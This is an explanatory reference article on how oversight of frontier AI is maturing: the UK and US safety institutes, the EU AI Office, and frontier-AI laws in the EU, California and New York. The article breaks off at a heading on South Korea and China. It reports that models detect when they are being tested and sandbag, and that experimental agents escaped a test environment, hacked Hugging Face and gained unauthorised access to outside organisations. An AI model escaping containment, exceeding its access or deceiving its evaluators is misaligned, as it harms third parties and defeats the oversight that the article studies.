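# How fast oversight of frontier AI is maturing: safety institutes, laws, standards and audits

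## What it means for an oversight institution to mature

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate software, where earlier AI systems usually did one job. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may be unremarkable in two years. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, reserved the term for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They included models that only might be dangerous because they wanted some duties to apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh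 (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also define the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

Oversight is the work that people outside the developer do to keep those risks acceptable. They have to find out what a model can do, decide how much risk is acceptable, check that developers stay within that limit, and correct them if they do not.

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with four other dangerous industries: nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies then have to demonstrate that their products meet it, and inspectors return repeatedly to check. For AI, Özcan found that companies mainly govern themselves and that government oversight rests mostly on voluntary commitments.

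### Which component does which job

Safety institutes are mainly responsible for finding out what a model can do. These government bodies test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, usually without power to compel anyone. Developers run their own tests, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. The report also finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do afterwards.

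Legislation and technical standards together determine what is acceptable. Legislators tend to write duties in general terms. Technical standards, which are agreed written specifications of how something must be built, tested or managed, turn those duties into requirements an engineer can measure. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of European product-safety law, which since the 1980s has relied on standards to define what a phrase like "sufficiently robust" requires of a product.

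In an independent audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Anderljung and colleagues wanted auditors to have expertise with the newest models, access that is close to realistic, and enough money and time. They worried that a shallow audit gives false assurance, which may be worse than no assurance.

Correction again depends on legislation. An authority with legal powers can fine a developer, publish its misconduct, or keep a product off the market. It can act after a breach or require a licence beforehand, as aviation and drug regulators do. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI activities.

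A gap in any one component limits the others. If a law demands "adequate" safety testing but no standard defines the term, an inspector has nothing to measure against, and the developer can defend almost any test. If the standard exists but no competent auditor does, developers judge their own compliance. Without a law requiring audits, auditors need the developer's consent, and the company that most needs an audit can refuse. If no public body can test models, legislators and regulators have to rely on the industry's account of what the technology does.

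The dependence is only partial, because a safety institute can do some of an auditor's work and a large customer can insist on a standard that no law requires. Anderljung and colleagues also saw voluntary certification as a way to build the organisations that binding rules would later need. These substitutes help most with developers who are already willing to cooperate.

### Four stages of maturity

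The scale below divides maturity into four stages and applies to safety institutes, laws, standards and audits. It is specific to this reference and is not an established measure. The stages are not based on age, because an institution can be old and still do little.

| Stage | Meaning | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Someone has set it up | A founding order, an adopted law, a published standard, or a firm that offers audits |
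| Capacity | It has staff, money and access | Technical staff in post, a recurring budget, and work on models before their release |
| Authority | It can compel | A legal power to demand information or stop a release, with a penalty for refusal |
| Effect | It measurably changes what developers do or how often harm occurs | A developer delays, alters or withdraws a model because of a finding, or the rate of incidents falls |

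Standards and audits have no powers of their own, so they reach the stage of authority when a law requires developers to follow the standard or submit to the audit.

The stages can occur out of order. An institute with good testers but no legal powers can have an effect by persuading a developer to fix a weakness, though that effect lasts only as long as the developer's goodwill. A law can grant authority on paper while the office that enforces it is still hiring. Effect is the hardest stage to observe. A developer that delays a release after a warning might have delayed it anyway, and incident counts are unreliable if few people report incidents. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how well current practices reduce risk, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking.

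Founding dates and budgets are easy to find, but they overstate maturity. In a hypothetical case, a country opens an AI institute in January 2024 with €40 million and 60 staff, and doubles both within two years. Under a letter of agreement, developers give the institute access to each new model for five days before release. In 2026 its testers report that one model gives workable help with breaking into power-grid software. The developer disagrees, releases the model on the planned date and stops giving the institute access. A chart of budgets would show that the institute grew by 100%, even though it had no effect on the one release that mattered.

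An oversight institution's budget can be a misleading measure of its maturity. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), the British government had committed £100 million over 18 months to its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the UK safety institute. That comes to about £67 million a year, between the roughly £36 million of the Office of Rail and Road and the £90 million of the Office for Nuclear Regulation. But the Taskforce's funding was a one-off sum, and it had no statutory power over developers, whereas the nuclear regulator had 671 staff and legal authority over safety and security at nuclear sites.

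International comparisons depend just as much on what one counts. Qiao and colleagues graded 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to August 31, 2026, and treated the top two of five grades as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reached those grades for setting standards, which required published national standards, membership of the international AI standards committee, and one supporting arrangement such as a certification scheme. Only about a quarter reached them for incident reporting, where the criteria include a legal duty to report and a public record of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. About one-fifth reached them for control over deployment, which required an authority to have begun suspending, withdrawing or restricting a system since 2024.

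So the share of countries that qualify falls as the evidence required moves from documents towards use. But the sample includes countries such as Ethiopia and Egypt, which have no frontier developer and less occasion to hold a model back, and the researchers may have missed arrangements that governments do not publicise. The grades also cover only arrangements and actions, so even a top grade does not show whether any harm was prevented.

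### The starting point in early 2023

In early 2023 no government had a safety institute for frontier AI, and the European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, was still a draft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had produced a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, Britain had set up an AI Standards Hub, and the European Commission had asked the European standards bodies to start preparing for the Act. In July, Anderljung and colleagues still described standards for the most advanced models as "nascent" and found no robust, comprehensive set of methods for testing dangerous capabilities. Regulators could see little of what developers were doing, and what they could see came mostly from private groups. Outside scrutiny of a new model depended on the developer arranging it. As late as October, the Ada Lovelace Institute judged that the British government relied largely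 on industry to understand AI. On the four-stage scale, a few general frameworks had reached the existence stage, and nothing specific to frontier AI had gone further.

### Why rules trail the technology

The first obstacle is that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), with autonomous cars and blockchain as examples. As a result, some activities fall under rules written for an older version of the technology, and others have no rules.

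Frontier AI is an extreme case. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. As an example of a rule that ages badly, they describe how some governments decide which models need extra safeguards by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer, so a model can become more capable in use without crossing the training threshold that triggers those safeguards.

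*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts about the future of European AI governance. Most expected AI to develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next decade, and considered that outcome very undesirable. They also thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict ever larger models for safety reasons. The panel may be wrong about how governments would behave after a serious accident.

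Besides speed, oversight faces a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, society can still change it easily, but too little is known about its harms to say what should change. Later the harms are clear, but change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why. Many effects appear only once many people use a product and adjust their lives around it. By then companies, workers and customers have a stake in keeping it as it is, and they resist controls.

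The two problems call for different remedies. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would solve the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because its members would not know what to write. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Better testing gives regulators more knowledge, and legal powers that exist before a harm appears give them more control, as long as someone keeps the detailed requirements up to date. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could become rigid.

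*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes decades of success with pollution and industrial safety, which refutes the strongest form of the dilemma, that effective control is impossible. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, but they did catch up. The article counts this as success only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible. It also reports good results in fields such as civil aviation and nuclear power, where knowledge was poor but control was strong, operators were capable, and people widely agreed that the risks needed strict control.

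The article lists artificial intelligence among the hard cases because the name covers so many different activities that a rule aimed at "AI" is likely to cover too much or too little. Frontier AI is a narrower category, and it has few developers to supervise because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues estimate. In that respect it is closer to nuclear power than to software in general. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their parameters. Nobody can recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards, so the period when they are easy to control ends the day they are released.

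Some people who worry about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, would like it to arrive later so that there is more time to prepare. How much an extra year would improve safety depends partly on how much oversight institutions improve in that year. Suppose that developers would otherwise make ten dangerous releases once such systems exist, and that current oversight would stop three. If another year of preparation raised that number to four, it would prevent one more dangerous release. If the year only added staff to an institute that developers are free to ignore, the number might stay at three. Technical safety research also advances with time, so institutions account for only part of the benefit.

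Nobody has measured that yearly improvement. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, and say the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build capacity. An estimate therefore has to start from the timing of specific steps, such as the lag between a law's proposal and the first duty it imposes, and from any evidence that developers then changed their behavior.

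## Government safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and other governments followed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain with a similar body, including France and Japan. The British and American institutes started with much the same job of testing advanced models before public release, with the developers' agreement. Three years later, the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and a growing budget, while the American one has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings.

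### How an institute tests a model

Before testing a model, an institute without legal powers has to ask the developer for access and agree with it on what the testers will see, for how long, and what they must keep confidential. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. These are written statements of intent, which courts do not normally enforce. Beaumont (2025), who directed the British institute at the time, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that all of the memoranda include commitments to work with the institute.

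Next the testers give the model tasks chosen to reveal a particular danger. To measure cyber misuse, for example, they can put it in a simulated computer network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes without help. To test safeguards, they pose as malicious users and try to get help the model should refuse. A "universal jailbreak" is a technique that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also studies whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them.

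Testers without a legal right to greater access depend on the developer's consent during the tests as well as before them. They work with whichever version of the model the developer provides, and can switch off its safeguards or read its internal reasoning only if the developer allows it. Models that recognise a test are another obstacle. Beaumont's staff were experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

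The institute then reports to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release. In 2025 the British testers worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse, and Beaumont reported that they found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. The developer decides whether to fix such flaws and whether to delay a release to do so.

The institute also reports to its own government through briefings for ministers and exercises with national security officials. A developer has less control over this step, but the access it gives the institute still limits how good the briefings can be.

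In December 2025, the British institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing and covered general trends in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and software engineering. Trends across many models are probably easier to publish than a harsh assessment of one, because a developer that feels exposed may share less about its next model.

### Britain's institute since 2023

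The British body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate after the 2025 change, covering both safety and security, whereas Beaumont wrote of "a clearer, more focused remit".

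The institute's technical staff passed 100 in the year to March 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). The department also reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. Thirty models in a little over two years is slightly more than one a month. Beaumont gave the same total in December 2025, so it is unclear from the published figures whether testing has sped up since then.

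In mid-2026 the institute put its funding at £66 million a year, about the same annual rate as the taskforce's one-off grant, though inflation meant the money bought less. But the institute now had what it called long-term resourcing commitments, which make it easier to hire and keep staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than private companies pay.

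The government promised larger sums in the autumn. On 24 October 2026, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. It gave no period, but if the money is spread over three years, the institute's annual budget would rise by about 60%, to £106 million. A month later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave a figure of £500 million, but that also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

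The Treasury's package also included a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the government is accepting large contributions in kind from companies whose products the institute tests.

The institute also moved closer to the prime minister during 2026. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In October the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, announced the institute's latest round of tests, and in November the institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister. Its website still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

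The leadership changed too. Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. By September Henry de Zoete had taken over, and by November he shared the post with Nate Burnikell. The testing and funding continued through these changes.

### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports of the request, write that the institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that tests of the latest generation of models were under way, after work with the developers and the US government.

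A month before the request, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the country's access to unreleased models "really, really unique". He told Reuters that only the United States had the same access, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

The interruption was short, but it is the clearest evidence that the institute's capacity depends on access to models before release. Its staff, money and software did not change during those 17 days, yet if a developer had released a new model then, the British testers might have first used it on the same day as the public. The developers' goodwill was not enough to guarantee access. The leading Western developers are mostly American, and their own government could persuade them to stop cooperating with a foreign one, apparently without a law or a public order.

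### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, with their concerns. The government published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day, and Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the transcript.

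In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. They said it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, which contains their main conclusion, they wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that if development continues as it is, AI may improve faster than people's means of supervising it, and that serious harm could follow.

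Burnham added that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are the prime minister's own and less cautious than the directors' wording. The newspaper also quoted a passage that Burnham did not read out, in which the directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

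The institute backed its warning with measurements. One tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute had found this length was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months means almost a threefold increase in a year, and doubling every five months means more than a fivefold increase, which is faster than any public body's staff or budget grows.

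The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter was signed, explains how AI could weaken oversight by speeding up AI research. New capabilities may then arrive faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks, and develop and test protections. The primer also notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

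An institute has some interest in stressing the danger it exists to study. But the Treasury had announced the extra £120 million five weeks earlier, so the letter was not a bid for that money, and the directors stated their uncertainty twice in the passages Burnham read. Their warning also reflects badly on their own field, because they told the prime minister that the techniques they test may not be good enough.

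The government responded quickly to the letter. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also wants independent experts to be able to check developers' risk management, and suggested that some might work inside the companies. For now, the government is asking developers to be transparent and offering them the institute's help, but it did not announce any new power to compel them.

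### Whether the institute should have legal powers

When the government was asked in Parliament in October 2025 whether it planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A medical regulator, for example, would deal with an AI tool that diagnoses patients. This approach works less well for the risks the institute studies. A model that can help someone break into a power grid is dangerous as soon as it is available, and no industry regulator is responsible for examining it before then.

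By August 2026 the government's position had loosened. Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force pre-release testing if that became the right mechanism, but did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". In October the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute that month as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

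Making tests compulsory is a smaller step than turning the institute into a regulator. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing and leave decisions about release to them or to another authority. The institute would remain a scientific body, but would no longer need to persuade reluctant companies to give it access. A full regulator would also decide whether a model was safe enough and punish developers who ignored its decision.

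The argument for compulsory testing is that, as with audits, a developer with something to hide can refuse a voluntary test. The main argument against it is that developers may cooperate less. They now give the institute what it calls privileged access to their development approaches, but a company that expects the institute to take enforcement action against it may hand over only what the law demands. That risk would be much smaller if a different body enforced the rules.

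A British law would also have limited reach. It could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but an American developer might launch there later or not at all. And if Washington again asked companies to withhold models that British law required them to submit, many would probably side with their own government.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that compelling access would take legislation, and they suggest how the institute could depend less on access. They want it to do more research on verifying developers' claims and to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, for example by setting requirements for anyone who evaluates AI in critical infrastructure. This work would be useful whatever the US government decided. But it would not replace examining new models early, which is the only one of these activities that can uncover a danger before release.

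Stronger powers would require more accountability, and the institute's record on accountability is mixed. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to press for a meeting it had requested in July. The institute had taken almost two months to confirm the request.

### The American centre

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that reflects President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "AI".

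The US center for AI safety receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The US spends far less than Britain on testing even though most of the companies whose models the center is supposed to assess are American.

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The government fired the first within days of hiring them in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce Department official had indicated Fall's appointment was always meant to be interim, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. More than three months later, it had not named one, and Arvind Raman, the head of the parent institute, was also running the centre.

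The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and then withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts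 the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

The centre's $20 million a year would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget before its October increase. The six-year total would be $120 million, less than the £120 million Britain added in a single announcement. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would also have to vote the money each year. For 2026 it had provided "up to" $10 million.

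The bill's greater value may be that it would make the centre harder to change or close. An administration can rename, redirect or wind down an office that exists only by executive decision. If a law establishes the office and lists its duties, abolishing it takes another law. Such a law would not have kept Fall in the job, however, and a government that dislikes an agency can still leave its top post empty. Other federal bills would go further and give the centre new powers over developers.

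### Two readings of the White House link

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials were asked in the autumn of 2026 to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear the centre will lose its independence. A finding that a model helps people make biological weapons would embarrass both the model's developer and an administration that wants American companies to lead, so staff who answer to the White House might soften or withhold it. In September Trump asked leading developers to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. If the centre cannot speak freely, there may be no other public check on their self-policing.

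Others expect the centre to become more influential. A small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and closeness to the president could bring prominence and perhaps money. In September the White House interrupted Britain's access to new models simply by asking, which lends this view some support. An office with that kind of influence behind it might persuade a developer to delay a dangerous release, which a $10 million technical unit could hardly do alone.

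Closeness to a head of government does not by itself determine whether an institute's work becomes public. The British institute has also moved closer to the prime minister, and Burnham published an unwelcome letter from it within a day. The American centre's work has been out of public view since before its reported arrangement with the White House, so the new reporting line cannot be the original cause. Burnham had no known obligation to publish the letter, and a later prime minister could withhold the next one.

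The two readings lead to different expectations for 2027. If the centre is gaining influence, it should get a permanent director and more money, and developers should start changing their models because of its findings. If it has lost its independence, its reports will stay unpublished or appear only when they suit the administration. By November 2026, none of the signs of growing influence had appeared.

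### The European AI Office and the wider network

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. Unlike the British and American bodies, it helps enforce a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission, working through the office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, so they are at most a few months old. The office also promotes AI in Europe, and not all of its staff work on safety.

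The other national institutes belong, with Britain's and America's, to an international network that began as a group of safety institutes. By December 2025 its members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It helps governments agree on methods but cannot compel anyone. Several members use Inspect, open-source testing software that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote, so new institutes need not build their own. In May and June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

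If Narayan was right that only Britain and the United States had access to unreleased models, most members of the network lack the access that makes an institute most useful. They can still study models after release, test how well those models work in local languages, and advise their own ministers. But the number of countries with an institute is a poor guide to how many governments can find a danger before the public is exposed to it.

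### Where each body stands

All of these bodies exist, which is the first of the four stages. They differ on the other three.

| Body | Capacity | Authority | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year before the latest increase, access before release | None | Developers have fixed weaknesses that it found |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year, no permanent director | None of its own | Hard to judge, since it has stopped publishing |
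| EU AI Office | Staff divided between safety and other work | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines | Too early to judge |
| Other national institutes | Mostly without access before release, by the British minister's account | Usually none | Unclear |

The British institute's entry under "effect" needs some caution because the evidence comes mainly from the institute itself, and the developers' own testers might have found some of the same flaws. Beaumont's ten achievements for 2025 include many repaired weaknesses but no delayed or cancelled release. Repairs are valuable, especially when they close a route to biological misuse, but they are also the changes developers make most willingly, because they cost little and improve the product.

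Britain's experience suggests that capacity can grow quickly when a government wants it to. In about three years, its institute went from an announcement to a body with over 100 technical staff and work on dozens of models. It outlasted a change of governing party in 2024 and another change of prime minister in 2026, and Burnham publicly credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding it. The American centre started at almost the same time, with most of the leading developers in its own country, but in 2026 alone it lost two directors and its public voice. Britain's institute also went through changes of name and director, so those don't explain the difference. It had a larger budget and governments that kept supporting it.

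The British institute probably ended 2026 stronger than it began, even allowing for the 17 days, while the American one ended it weaker. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but they show that safety institutes don't always become more effective each year. An estimate of what one more year would add therefore has to allow for a loss. Britain's gains could also be reversed, because the institute has no statute of its own and a future government could shrink it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

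## Laws for frontier models

The British and American institutes cannot compel developers, but several other governments have passed laws that frontier developers must obey. Three intervals measure how quickly those laws took hold: from proposal to adoption, from adoption to the date the first duty applied, and from that date to the first enforcement.

### The three lags

In the table, a law counts as adopted when it gets final approval or signature. Enforcement means the first formal step an authority takes under the law, even if that is only a request for information or, in China, a decision on whether a service may launch. If only fines counted, the enforcement column would probably be empty. The lags are in calendar months, up to December 2026.

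| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duty | First enforcement | Lags in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 (requests for information) | 37, 15, 12 |
| California, SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | None | 7 to the veto |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None known | 8, 4, at least 11 |
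| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not yet possible | 9, 13 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Mid-2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 | None known | About 6, 13 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 (first approvals) | 3, 1, 0 |

The EU and California each took about a year and a half to agree on rules for frontier models. The EU looks far slower if the count starts with the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, but that proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments first added some in December 2022, and after ChatGPT became popular the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models", according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Counted from December 2022, adoption took 17 months. California's SB 53 took eight months, but it followed a failed bill,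 SB 1047. Counted from the introduction of that bill, the state took 19 months.

### The European Union's model rules

Under the AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply.

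These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU kept to this date even though it postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office began using its powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright.

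By then the office also had specific incidents to ask about. In July, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

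In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had first read the documents the companies volunteered and found them insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

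Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. In its 2025 guidelines, however, the Commission took the view that the duties for systemic-risk models apply throughout a model's life. If developers succeed in arguing that the exemption applies, the EU's rules will not cover accidents that happen while a company is still building or testing a model.

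The Commission can fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. But no fine or restriction under the model rules had become public by early December. The Commission now has the authority to enforce the law, but there is little evidence yet that the law affects what developers release.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training and make sure they could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked their compliance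 every year.

Wiener softened the bill in August 2024 after objections from developers, investors and several members of Congress. The amendments removed a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. The legislature passed this version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that the bill singled out large, expensive models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

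Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report in June 2025 emphasised transparency. Wiener revised SB 53 to reflect that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but developers of every size must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

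SB 53 has no ban on unreasonably risky releases and no shutdown or audit requirements. A draft from the summer of 2025 required annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

The standard of conduct also changed. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. Under SB 53, it can mostly ask whether the developer published what it had to and did what it promised, so the law constrains a company less if the company promises less. SB 53 still gives the public and the attorney general a written commitment to hold the company to. Before 2026, a developer could drop a safety policy without breaking any California law written for AI.

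### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act shrank in a similar way. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, and in June they passed a version that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it using SB 53 as a template. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

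New York kept a tighter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. It also added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. These duties start in January 2027, so for now the Act's only effect is whatever preparation developers are doing.

CSIS sees an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. In both states, that consensus formed after stricter versions of the legislation had failed, so it is better evidence of what governors would sign than of what reduces risk.

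### South Korea and China

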